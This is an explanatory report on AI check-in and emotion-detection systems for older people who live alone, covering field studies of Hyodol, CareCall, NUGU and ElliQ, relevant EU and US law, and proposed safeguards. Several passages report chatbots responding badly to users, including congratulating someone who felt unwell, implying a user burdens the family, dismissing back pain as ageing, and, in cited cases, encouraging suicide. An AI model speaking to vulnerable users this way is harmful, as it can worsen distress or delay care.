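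| System | What it registers | Who learns of a problem | Errors counted in field studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyodol, a doll | Positive, neutral or negative answers about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medicines | Guardians and welfare centres | Only those of an experimental depression model |
| CareCall, a telephone service | Good or bad news about meals, sleep, health, going out and exercise; signs of an emergency | Local officials or hired staff | Only those for Covid-19 symptoms, in 2020 |
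| NUGU, a smart speaker | Whether the user answered; the words "Help me" | Health centre staff; a security company | Three false alarms; no count of missed emergencies |

### A doll that asks about mood

Hyodol is a soft doll with the persona of a young grandchild. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). The doll asks questions every morning and afternoon. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that software transcribes the answers and a language model labels each one positive, neutral or negative, which is sentiment analysis. The researchers don't report how often the labels are right.

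They did test whether such records can reveal depression. They trained a model on 170 users, combining the share of positive answers with measures such as how often people ate, did the doll's quizzes, chatted with it and patted it. They then tried the model on 45 other users, whom they had assessed with questionnaires and, where these raised concerns, video interviews. The model flagged 9 of the 10 people whose depression called for a referral, but also 28 of the other 35. Only 24% of the flagged users had depression of this kind, compared with 22% of all 45 users.

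Jung, Lee and colleagues attribute the model's poor performance on the second group partly to a difference between the groups, since 28% of people in the first had symptoms, compared with 73% in the second. But the model had hardly worked on the first group either. Its best Youden's J in the training data was 0.11. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The doll doesn't use the model yet. The researchers suggest that a flag should at first lead only to a small step, such as a short phone call from a welfare centre.

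A better model may be possible, because this one did not use what people said in free conversation or how they sounded. The quizzes and chats contributed more to its predictions than the sentiment of the answers did. This is consistent with the clinical advice to ask what an older person has stopped doing, but because the model was so weak, its ranking of inputs is only weak evidence.

A longer study, *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), followed 278 users for about six months. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. The number at high risk of depression on the Geriatric Depression Scale fell from 92 to 51. But the study had no comparison group, and participants also had home care and video sessions with clinicians. The season may have helped too, since the first survey ran from December to March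 and the second from July to November.

Among the 14 participants with a clinical diagnosis of significant depressive symptoms, the average PHQ-9 score rose from 5.1 to 6.9. A higher score means worse symptoms, though this rise could be chance. Fourteen people are too few to rule out a benefit, but they are the kind of people a daily mood check is supposed to help.

### Telephone calls from CareCall

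CareCall, from the South Korean internet company Naver, works over an ordinary telephone. Its only published error counts in these studies come from its first use. In spring 2020, it called people in the city of Seongnam twice a day if they had been in contact with Covid-19 patients, and asked about fever and breathing symptoms. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020), most of them Naver employees, checked the logs of 13,904 calls in *CareCall*. The system wrongly registered symptoms in 257 of 27,808 exchanges (0.92%) and missed one report of symptoms.

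The system missed one report of symptoms, but its sensitivity is unknown because the paper doesn't give the total number of people who reported symptoms. One miss in 10 reports would be poor, while one in 500 would be excellent. The questions were factual and needed only a yes or a no, but the system still had trouble with older people, who answered more freely and voiced their feelings. In one sample call, someone says they have no fever and adds, "Too stressful." The system replies "Okay" and asks about a cough.

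Since late 2021, CareCall has used a language model to hold open-ended conversations of a few minutes. According to *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a classifier then marks each of the five health topics as positive, negative or unknown and checks for emergency signs such as chest pain, dizziness or difficulty breathing. Staff see the results on a screen and can play the recording.

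Mood is not one of the five topics, but sleep, meals and going out often change in depression, so the calls might still detect it. Whether they do is unknown. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, studied 80 people with dementia, 34 of whom had scores indicating major depressive symptoms before the calls began. Comparing those scores with the call reports would have shown how many of the 34 the system detected. The researchers instead compared scores before and after 31 weeks of calls. The median fell from 8.5 to 6 out of 15, but again there was no control group. They report about 30,000 users in March 2025, and their paper, like the earlier ones, has co-authors from Naver.

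The fullest account of mistakes comes from a pilot in Seoul with 301 people, mostly on low incomes and in their 40s to 60s. Jo, Epstein and colleagues interviewed users, developers and the part-time workers who monitored the calls. Two workers learned from recordings that a user had been in hospital, and phoned to ask what was wrong. But a developer recalled the system saying "Congratulations!" to someone who felt unwell. Another developer remembered it saying that it hoped a user would stay healthy so as not to burden the family. An older person who already thinks the family would be better off without them could take that remark very badly. The interviews can't show how common such replies were.

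Many users wanted CareCall to detect emergencies and call an ambulance. The developers refused to offer this because they didn't trust the detection enough and didn't want to promise to catch emergencies and then miss even one.

A later version stores information from earlier calls. Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure*, compared 66 people who used this version with 81 who used the old one, and found that the first group gave more detail about their health. The memory covers health, meals, sleep, pets and places the user visits, so it would include a bereavement only if the user connected the loss with one of these topics.

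### Smart speakers and ElliQ

SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, makes the NUGU speaker. *SILVER FRIEND* (Kim, 2019) describes an early project that gave the speaker to 90 older people on low incomes who lived alone, partly to speed up the response to emergencies. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a later six-month test of a fuller programme with 100 people, about two-thirds of whom lived alone. One of the researchers in the later study works at SK Telecom.

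The speaker asked simple questions every day and logged whether the person responded. Saying "Help me" connected the person to a control centre staffed day and night. The speaker made this connection three times, each time because it had misinterpreted a voice command.

The programme recorded no real emergency, but it could record only those in which someone called out. Forty of the 100 participants had fallen in the year before the study, so some of them probably fell during it, but none used the speaker to get help. Those who did fall may have got up unaided, been out of the speaker's range or forgotten the phrase.

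Patients received five automated phone calls during the six months with questions about their health, anxiety and everyday abilities, and staff reviewed the results monthly. The calls relied on patients to report their feelings rather than detecting them, and a worrying answer could wait as long as a month for review.

ElliQ, a talking desktop robot sold in the United States, starts conversations on its own, asks about health and suggests activities. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites a study in which 80% of 173 users said they felt less lonely with it. Other users found its unprompted talk intrusive or patronising, or thought it lacked compassion. Neither result shows how accurately ElliQ judges a user's state.

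All these functions could work without emotion detection. Because the software is proprietary, outsiders can't tell how ElliQ learns from its users. The company also updates it every three to four weeks, so an error rate measured one month might not hold the next. A family that wants to use ElliQ to monitor someone would need to ask the company whether the device estimates mood at all, and who gets the alert.

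### What field studies usually measure

Few error rates are available, partly because researchers seldom try to measure them. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers containing 78 studies. The most common scales measured loneliness, depression, quality of life and ease of use. Sixty-five of the studies had fewer than 50 older participants.

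Of the 36 studies that reported an effect on health, 26 found a positive one, but only five studies based their results on more than two months of observation. In one trial, a coaching program got people to walk more at first, but the effect was no longer significant after a year. Only 34 of the 78 studies reported participants' living conditions, so most can't show whether people who live alone fare differently.

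A typical study can therefore show whether users felt less lonely after a few weeks, but not how often the device missed that someone was in distress. Counting misses requires assessing everyone independently, including the people the system classifies as well. Jung, Lee and colleagues did this with Hyodol, and the weakness of their model would not be visible otherwise.

The field studies mostly document small mistakes. Serious harm to an older user would be more likely to appear in a complaint, an inquest or a court case than in research that compares questionnaire scores or interviews regular users.

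### What living alone changes

Many people live alone and like it. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* describes loneliness as distress over relationships that fall short of what a person needs, which people can also feel in company. But whether or not they are lonely, people who live alone lack the unplanned safeguards that a household provides.

Patients who live alone have no one at home to correct a wrong reading. If a tablet tells a woman that she seems sad, her husband can say that she always looks like that when she reads. If she lives alone, she has only her own judgement to rely on, and people tend to defer to a sensor even about their own feelings. A relative's view matters even more in dementia. Of the 80 people with dementia in the study by Kang and colleagues, 59 lived alone.

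People who share a home also notice things that nobody mentions, such as an untouched dinner or a week of unopened post. CareCall phoned the people with dementia twice a week for about a minute and a half each time, and its only information about them was what they said in those three minutes.

Help also takes longer to reach patients who live alone. In the NUGU programme, the speaker normally alerted staff after three days without a response, and staff reviewed these alerts on working days. If a man answered the speaker on Wednesday morning and collapsed that afternoon, he would miss Thursday, Friday and Saturday, and staff would see the alert on Monday, five days after his fall. Participants could choose a different waiting period, but a shorter one would also produce more alerts about people who were just away from home.

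For a patient who lives alone, talking to the chatbot may be the main conversation of the day. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone and became severely depressed after back surgery, says in the Geo News report that she prefers her Hyodol doll to people. The doll tells her that it loves her. If a chatbot like this agreed too readily with a gloomy belief she had about her daughter, there might be nobody else to question that belief.

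The grandchild persona could also affect the readings. Many people hide their troubles from their grandchildren, and some may do the same with a doll that behaves like a grandchild. This is a guess, but the maker could test it by comparing what users tell the doll with what they tell a nurse.

### When distress goes unnoticed

Suppose an 82-year-old widower gets two automated calls a week. He has stopped seeing his friends and eats little besides toast. He answers the question about meals by saying he has eaten, and the question about his health by saying, "Oh, I'm managing." The system marks his answer about meals as positive and his answer about health as positive or unknown.

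The worker who monitors him is also responsible for 25 other people. One of the Seoul workers said she mostly focused on the users she was concerned about. That is a sensible use of time, but users whose records look reassuring get less attention. If the system misses his distress on Monday, the worker has less reason to listen to Thursday's recording.

His daughter may relax too. In the study by Jang and colleagues, carers felt less strongly after six months that they were the only person their relative could depend on. That is a relief for carers, but the study did not measure whether they also phoned or visited less. If they did, the person most likely to notice a change would have fewer chances to notice it.

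Tests have shown that detectors miss understated distress. The likely harm is weeks or months of untreated depression, and at worst a suicide that someone might have prevented. The link from a missed sign to these harms is inferred. A person who listened to the recordings could catch signs that the detector missed. One Seoul worker had 26 users with two calls each a week. At two to three minutes a call, listening to them all would take about two hours of her 16-hour week.

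### When the alarm is false

Jang and colleagues documented three mistaken calls for help. Control centre staff could talk to the person through the speaker or by phone before sending anyone, and the paper describes no harm.

Such an alarm could go worse for someone who lives alone. Suppose a woman takes out her hearing aids in the evening and turns up the television, and the speaker mistakes a line of dialogue for "Help me". She hears neither the voice from the speaker nor the telephone, so the control centre thinks she may have collapsed and sends an ambulance. If she lived with a husband, he would have answered the phone. Instead, the ambulance crew gives her a bad fright and may break the lock to get in. If she unplugs the speaker the next day, it can't help her when she does fall.

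A false alarm about mood usually brings a slower and gentler response. With the experimental Hyodol model, about three in four calls would go to people without depression that needed a referral. Whether the call does harm depends on who makes it and how the user feels about it. Workers in Seoul said that some users cried when a human called, and that one would otherwise not have spoken that day. She might welcome a call prompted by a mistaken alert. Someone who fears ending up in a care home could take the same call as a warning and answer "fine" from then on, however they felt.

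In both situations, the user is best placed to correct the mistake if the caller starts with an open question. The effect on how openly users talk later is an inference, because the field studies did not track what people disclosed after a false alarm.

### When the chatbot takes illness for emotion

Suppose a man with heart failure tells his chatbot, "I woke up frightened last night and couldn't settle." The chatbot detects fear and suggests a breathing exercise. He sits up on the edge of the bed to do it and feels better, so he and the chatbot both conclude that he was anxious.

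But heart failure can cause fluid to collect in the lungs when a person lies flat, and sitting up eases the breathlessness. Sitting up may have helped him more than the exercise did. The chatbot records that he was anxious and then felt better, and the same thing happens the next night. The fluid keeps building up until he needs emergency treatment, which a change of tablets a few days earlier might have prevented.

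Someone who lived with him would probably notice the extra pillows, the swollen ankles or the pause on the stairs. Since he lives alone, the best chance of catching the problem is a nurse who calls and hears him stop for breath, or a chatbot that asks about breathing before it offers comfort. CareCall's list of emergency signs helps because it includes difficulty breathing, whatever the person's mood. It can still fail if he says only that he "got into a bit of a state".

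This path rests on clinical knowledge and reasoning rather than a documented case. Researchers have had little chance to observe it in the field, since An and colleagues found only two studies that recruited people with physical health problems such as diabetes. Yet such problems are common among people who receive these calls. Jo, Epstein and colleagues interviewed five CareCall users, and two had some paralysis on the right side, one of them in the face. CareCall has no camera, but a system with one could misread a partly paralysed face every day.

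A chatbot can also dismiss a symptom of illness as old age. A CareCall developer said the system was likely to answer a complaint of backache with "It happens as we age", and thought this might be fine for someone in their 70s. But new back pain at that age can come from a broken vertebra, so the reply could delay a diagnosis even though it sounds kind.

### When the chatbot takes emotion for illness

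The choice of questions can also cause the opposite mistake. A recently widowed woman tells an automated caller that she isn't hungry, sleeps badly and hasn't been out. The system correctly records three negative health signals. A worker phones, arranges meal deliveries and suggests that she see a doctor about her sleep. The doctor may prescribe sleeping tablets, but nobody asks about her husband.

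Users in Seoul complained that CareCall asked whether they had seen a doctor whenever they said they felt unwell. The question is reasonable once, but it does little to help someone whose trouble is grief. It is unknown whether any user's depression went untreated as a result.

The harm is usually less urgent than in the case of the man with heart failure, because it is safer to err toward a medical check. If the widow reports a tight chest, staff should treat it as a possible heart attack even if she is grieving, especially since bereavement raises the risk of one. But if the mistake is repeated, she may conclude after several normal test results that nobody can help her, and staff may stop taking her chest pain seriously. A doctor who asks about her mood as well as her heart could catch the mistake at the first visit, and so could a friend who knows about the funeral.

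### Is an imperfect check better than none?

Many users would consider these worries irrelevant. One participant in the Seoul discussion groups had signed up for check-up calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church because they feared dying alone. That fear is realistic. Geo News reports that South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and were not found for a long time. Even a system that only detects when someone stops answering could bring help sooner to some people in this situation.

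Some people also prefer a machine. One participant with depression found it hard to turn down friends who rang to suggest dinner, but felt no such pressure from CareCall. Others felt guilty about adding to the work of overstretched officials. The neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, who has used ElliQ herself, calls AI a supplement to human contact for people who live alone, not a replacement for it (Desai, 2026, *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors*).

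*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month controlled study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had a care robot. Changes in social isolation, loneliness and depression differed significantly between the two groups, and users said the robot kept them company and helped restore their routine. The review also reports a study of Hyodol users in which the reductions in loneliness and depression were not significant.

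These studies are a good argument for regular contact, but a weaker one for emotion detection. Users liked being phoned, being asked how they had slept and being able to talk about their drawings. People in trouble were helped by a human who listened to the recording and phoned back. None of the studies tested what emotion detection itself added.

The argument also assumes that patients would otherwise get no check-ins. In Seoul, officials continued to make their own calls alongside the automated ones. If a city replaced those calls with the system, the system should be compared with a person who calls less often but can hear that something is wrong.

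A device can't reach everyone who lacks company. Jang and colleagues enrolled 100 people, but they excluded 128 others for poor hearing and 59 for cognitive impairment, and another 250 refused to take part. If a health centre paid for its speakers by cutting home visits, many of these people would lose their visits and get nothing in return.

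## Laws and safeguards for using emotion detection with patients

Most of the systems in those field studies rely on what people say rather than how they say it, and European law treats a patient's words quite differently from their voice or face. US state laws differ on whether software should look for signs of distress at all.

### What counts as emotion recognition in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are data that software derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, gait or heartbeat. EU data protection law counts such data as biometric only if they can identify a person. The AI Act does not require this, so software that infers emotions from a voice counts as emotion recognition even if nobody uses it to identify the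 speaker.

Typed words appear to fall outside the definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists software that infers emotions from the content of typed text as an example that does not use biometric data, while software that infers them from typing rhythm does. The text example is about the tone of an article, not a patient's messages, and the guidelines are a draft. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned uses of AI also treat written text differently from keystrokes and posture, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025).

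Software that looks for sadness in a patient's typed message, such as "I'm fine, I just didn't sleep again", does not count as an emotion recognition system. It does count as one if she says those words aloud and it analyses her pitch. A system that transcribes her speech and analyses only the words would probably not count as one, but a clinic should take legal advice before relying on that.

This boundary makes more sense as a protection of privacy than as a safeguard against inaccuracy, because people can choose their words in a way they can't choose their resting face. The Commission's draft criticises emotion recognition for limited reliability and for working poorly across people and situations, but tests on patients' writing have found the same problems.

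Two further limits on the definition matter in health care. First, software performs emotion recognition when it concludes that a patient is happy, but not when it only detects that she is smiling. Second, pain and fatigue count as physical states, so software that labels a lowered brow "pain" falls outside the definition, even though labeling the same brow "anger" would be emotion recognition.

A voice test for depression would probably still count as high-risk even if its maker argued that depression is an illness, not an emotion. The *Draft Guidelines* also treat software as high-risk if it sorts patients by stage of disease from the way they walk, because it infers health information from biometric data, much as a voice test for depression does.

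### European duties and dates

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | A ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are talking to an AI system and that emotion recognition is in use |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products |

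The EU AI Act's ban on emotion detection protects workers and students, so it doesn't cover a patient at home. It could still affect a care home whose tablets detect emotion in the voices of staff as well as residents. Recital 44 of the act gives therapeutic use as an example of the medical exception. The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret that exception narrowly, so an employer can't rely on it to monitor workers' general stress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that systems that qualify for the exception still count as high-risk.

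The organisation that decides to use emotion recognition, such as a clinic, must tell people about it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), patients must know by the time they are first exposed to it, even if the software analyses the recording later. The clinic can tell them in writing, aloud or with an icon. The best way may depend on whether they are elderly or have a disability, since someone with poor sight, for example, is better served by a spoken sentence than a pop-up.

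Telling patients that their emotions are being analysed does not make the analysis lawful. Data protection law requires the clinic to explain why it analyses their emotions, but the AI Act does not. The act also exempts purely private use, so a son who uses an emotion-detecting camera on his mother at home has no duty under the act to tell her, though the company behind the camera may have one.

A chatbot that analyses only typed text must make clear that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious, but this part of the act doesn't require anyone to reveal that the chatbot estimates the patient's mood. Data protection law adds some protection because it treats a note that a patient seems depressed as health data, whatever the software derived it from. The clinic therefore needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as providing care.

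The heavier duties for high-risk systems require a maker to manage risks, use suitable training and test data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A clinic must assign that oversight to staff with the right training. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. A voice detector already on the market in December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one that its maker intends for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

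Makers can also declare that a system on the high-risk list poses too little risk to belong there, unless it profiles people. A chatbot that keeps a record of one patient's moods is almost certainly profiling that patient.

### When the software is a medical device

In Europe and the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. Software sold to detect depression, or to tell a nurse which patients need treatment, usually is a medical device, while a companion chatbot that softens its tone when a user sounds sad usually isn't. The same classifier can therefore be a medical device in one app and a wellness feature in another, and the "wellness" label is not evidence that it works.

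In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before sale. AI in a medical device that needs this assessment will count as high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028, even if it analyses only text. A text detector can therefore fall outside the rules on emotion recognition and still have nearly the same duties because it is a medical device. If a voice detector falls under both sets of rules, its maker follows the medical device procedure.

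US law does not count software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. On 6 November 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, held an advisory meeting on mental health devices that use generative AI. It had not authorised any such device by then. The advisers, whose advice does not bind the agency, considered a hypothetical chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression. They discussed what evidence it would need before release and how to monitor it afterwards.

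### Illinois against New York and California

Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Unlike the EU definition, this wording isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers typed text. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

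New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, covers chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, remember earlier conversations and ask unprompted questions about feelings. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring those users to a crisis service. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required a similar protocol since January 2026. Operators in California must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

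As written, these laws don't conflict, because Illinois restricts therapists and anyone who offers therapy, while New York and California regulate companies that run companion chatbots. A company can comply with all three by offering a companion chatbot that doesn't claim to provide therapy.

In practice, the Illinois and New York laws have opposite effects. Suppose a therapist in Chicago wants clients to use a chatbot that looks for signs of suicide risk between sessions. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against it because suicidal thinking is a mental state. In New York, a companion app with no clinician involved must look for the same signs. The person best able to respond to a warning may therefore be unable to use software to get it.

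Separating what a user states from what software infers can reduce the conflict. A chatbot that gives a crisis number when someone writes "I want to kill myself" is responding to a statement, so it is less clearly "detecting" a mental state. But older people often express a wish to die indirectly, and software would have to infer it. Illinois could solve the problem by explicitly allowing crisis detection that alerts a licensed professional.

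Neither the New York law nor the California law sets a minimum sensitivity or a limit on false alarms. California's annual count of referrals will show how often chatbots responded to a crisis, but not how many crises they missed. A referral is also only a message on a screen, which may not be enough for an 85-year-old who has never phoned a helpline.

Many health chatbots will also fall outside these laws. A program that asks a heart patient about weight and breathing is neither therapy nor a companion. But it may count as a companion in New York if it starts to remember her stories and ask how she feels, and as therapy in Illinois if its maker promises to improve her mood.

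### A risk analysis of depression chatbots

Because the laws leave so much open, developers have to work out many of the risks themselves. Denecke and Gabarron show one way to do this in *The ethical aspects of integrating sentiment and emotion analysis in chatbots*. They used two sets of guiding questions. One covers ethical issues such as harm, privacy and fairness. The other was made for digital treatments and covers 15 topics, including who the users are, how they might misuse the product and who should not use it. Each researcher listed risks separately. They then met to merge their lists and looked for examples in 23 articles about 15 chatbots.

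Some of the risks they found arise because emotions are hard to detect accurately. Patients may hide their feelings, use irony or write too little to interpret, and depression can make it harder to express emotion. Other risks arise when a chatbot seems to understand patients, who may then trust it as they would a therapist and tell it things it can't handle. If it is always polite and never upset, they may also lose practice in dealing with people who are rude or upset. Stored readings also add up to an emotional profile that someone could steal or misuse.

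Their remedies depend mostly on people and procedures. They recommend a way for patients to move from the chatbot to a human therapist, supervision by health professionals, training data from mental health care, and separate consent for the chatbot and the emotion analysis. They also suggest that chatbots may be unsuitable for people at high risk of suicide. This advice is hard to apply because a clinic may not know who is at high risk, and identifying those people is one reason to use emotion detection.

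The analysis is useful as a checklist, but it can't show which risks are common or which remedies work. Only two people carried it out, one with a background in psychology and the other in computer science, and they recommend that a panel of experts and users do it in future. They didn't cover emotion detection from voice or faces, which raises further problems, such as the reduced facial expression that Parkinson's disease can cause. In the two gravest cases they cite, chatbots encouraged suicide, but the failure was in what the chatbots said rather than in emotion detection.

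### Ask first, and let the patient correct the guess

Asking the patient before acting on an emotion reading is the best-supported safeguard, because short questionnaires detect depression better than the voice test did and users can correct a chatbot that checks its understanding. Asking helps against all four ways a wrong reading can harm someone who lives alone, although it doesn't work when a person hides distress. The main drawback is that it can irritate patients, and someone who has to explain every morning that she isn't sad may soon stop answering.

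In an emergency, a chatbot must act without waiting for the patient to answer. If she reports chest pain or struggles to breathe, it should immediately alert someone and tell her to call for help. If she has hinted at suicide, it shouldn't conclude that she is safe because she answers "no" to one question.

The wording of the question matters too. *Enhancing Empathy in Text-Based Teletherapy with Emotional State Inference* (Kearns, 2023) uses a definition of clinical empathy that includes telling patients what one has understood and checking whether it is right. In its journaling exercise, a program asked people about an event and then asked them to say in one or two words how it had made them feel. They gave 217 different answers across 3,465 entries. One person with a stressed and difficult son answered "overwhelmed", which isn't on Ekman's list of six emotions.

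When a chatbot detects a possible emotion, it should mention the behavior behind the guess rather than name the emotion. "You've written less than usual this week. How have things been?" is easier for a patient to correct than "You seem sad", because it doesn't suggest a feeling. This wording takes no extra work to build, but it makes the chatbot's answers less tidy to store. The evidence for it is indirect. People tend to accept a sensor's account of their feelings, but researchers have not shown that this wording prevents that.

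### Compare patients with themselves

A personal baseline protects people whose normal face, voice or way of writing looks like distress. Suppose a man's daily answers average 20 words with a standard deviation of 6. An answer of 8 words is two standard deviations below his average:

(8 − 20) / 6 = −2

An 8-word answer is normal for a man who always writes 8 words. Even the man who usually writes more would write that little about twice in three months by chance, if his answer lengths follow a bell curve, so one short answer shouldn't trigger an alert.

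Comparing patients with their own baseline has a serious flaw if a patient is already depressed when recording starts, because the software will treat signs of depression as normal. A baseline that updates every week can also shift along with a slow decline, so the software never detects it. A clinic can reduce both problems by assessing the patient at the start and keeping the first baseline for comparison. This takes staff time, and the software provides little information during the first weeks.

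The evidence for using personal baselines comes from related problems. Rescaling made a model of American faces work much better in Japan, and experienced observers of people with Alzheimer's disease listened for changes from each speaker's usual pattern. A direct test would compare personal and general thresholds in the same older patients.

### Set thresholds by the cost of each error

No single threshold suits every use of a reading. Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs help, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the harm of a false alarm. An alert does less expected harm than silence when

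*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a case of depression is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call, a nurse should call whenever the probability of depression is above 10%. If wrongly entering "depressed" in the medical record is as bad as wrongly leaving it out, the software should enter it only when the probability is above 50%. In the earlier example of a voice test for 1,000 users, 24% of flagged people were depressed. Under these assumptions, that justifies a phone call but not an entry in the record.

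The formula makes explicit that clinics have to decide how bad each error is. Patients may disagree with those decisions, especially if they fear losing their independence. False alarms also become more harmful with repetition, since a tenth needless call is worse than the first. The calculation works only if cases given a 10% probability turn out to be real one time in ten, which was not true of the small language model that was almost always confident.

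### Test by age and illness

There is good evidence for testing detectors on each patient group separately, since an average can hide the patients for whom a detector fails. The voice test for depression missed more cases in people over 60. Adjusting the training of face detectors closed more than half of the gap in performance between age groups, but developers have to measure such a gap before they can adjust for it.

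The main burden of testing is finding enough patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs about 62 people with the condition. If one in ten patients is depressed, that means testing roughly 620 people for a single group, such as people over 80 with heart failure. Smaller companies could pool their data, or test only the groups they plan to serve and tell clinics which groups they left out.

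In Europe, privacy law is now a weaker excuse for not testing for bias. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets makers and users of all kinds of AI systems process sensitive data, such as health data, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict conditions.

### Consent and an off switch

A clinic should ask for a patient's consent to each use of emotion detection separately, because adjusting the tone of a reply, storing a reading and alerting a relative have very different consequences. A patient who agrees to use a chatbot to help manage her medication has not necessarily agreed to have her moods recorded. The clinic should also tell her how often the alerts are wrong.

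Asking patients for separate consent to emotion detection prevents unwelcome surprises and gives them a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't make the detection more accurate. Surveys indirectly support separate consent, since people's views of emotion detection depend heavily on its purpose. Asking separately makes the initial conversation longer, and some patients will refuse. If a patient has dementia, the clinic may need to assess whether they can decide, involve their legal representative, and ask again as their condition changes.

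Consent also means little if the patient can't change her mind. If emotion detection has its own off switch, she can stop it when it keeps misreading her and leave on a device that could call for help. But patients may turn detection off as they become more depressed, just when it might be useful. No trials have measured how often that happens.

The best compromise is probably to let patients switch off all mood inference, while the chatbot still responds to explicit statements about suicide and to physical emergencies. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol regardless of this setting. When a patient switches mood inference off, the chatbot should confirm the change in plain words and not report it to relatives as a warning sign.

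### Staff the alert line

An alert helps only if someone reads it in time and can act on it. Among 1,000 users who are well, the daily check with 98% specificity described earlier would produce about 20 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, staff would spend five hours a day on false alarms, including at weekends, in addition to the time needed for real problems.

Staffing is the most expensive safeguard, and a service that can't afford it should offer fewer kinds of alert rather than let them pile up. In the South Korean smart speaker programme, an alert about someone who had stopped responding could go unanswered over a weekend. The telephone pilot in Seoul, where workers listened to recordings and phoned back, offers modest evidence for human follow-up, but no study has directly compared staffed and unstaffed alerts.

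Every alert should include the patient's own words and the reason it was sent. A nurse can do more with "I just dread the nights" than with "negative emotion, 0.82". Patients also need to know when nobody is reading their messages, so that they don't ask for help at midnight and assume a nurse has seen it.

### A widow with heart failure

Edith, an invented patient, is 81 and has heart failure. She has lived alone since her husband Tom died four months ago. Her clinic in Dublin has given her a tablet with a chatbot that asks about her weight, breathing and sleep every morning, and she types her answers.

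A nurse sets up the software with Edith at home. Edith agrees that it may analyse what she types and alert the clinic, but she refuses voice and camera analysis and doesn't want her daughter to receive alerts. Since the system uses only typed words, the AI Act's duty to disclose emotion recognition probably doesn't apply, but the nurse explains the analysis anyway. She also goes through the Geriatric Depression Scale with Edith, so that the clinic knows how Edith was when the baseline began.

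In the third week Edith types, "Dreadful night. Sat up in the chair till five. No use making a fuss." The detector rates sadness as the most likely emotion. The chatbot asks whether she was short of breath when she lay down and what she weighs today, instead of offering a relaxation exercise or recording a low mood. She answers that lying flat was difficult and that she has gained more than two kilograms in three days.

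Edith's heart failure may be getting worse, so the chatbot sends the nurse on duty an alert with her words and weight. The nurse phones Edith, hears her pausing for breath and arranges for a doctor to see her that day. The chatbot's routine questions about breathing and weight would have caught this without emotion detection.

Two weeks later her breathing is better, but for four days in a row her answers have been 6 words long instead of about 20. The chatbot mentions this and asks how things have been. She replies that she sat on her glasses. The chatbot records this as the reason for the short answers and sends no alert. A system that inferred depression from the short answers would have been wrong, and the mistake might still have been in her record at her next appointment.

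Then, on a Sunday, Edith types, "I'll be glad when I'm with Tom again." This could express religious comfort or a wish to die, so the chatbot asks directly whether she is thinking of ending her life. She says no, she just misses him. The chatbot still gives her a crisis line number, alerts the weekend nurse and tells Edith that a nurse will ring, because missing a real risk would be far worse than an unnecessary call. The nurse asks about Tom, suicide and what Edith has stopped doing since the funeral. Edith has given up her choir because she can't face coming home to an empty house. With her agreement, the nurse arranges an appointment with her doctor and asks a friend from the choir to bring her home afterwards.

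In the spring, Edith tires of questions about her mood and switches off the emotion analysis. The chatbot keeps asking about her weight and breathing, and it would still alert the clinic if she wrote that she wanted to kill herself. Her daughter receives no message about the change. At the next visit, the nurse asks Edith how she has been.
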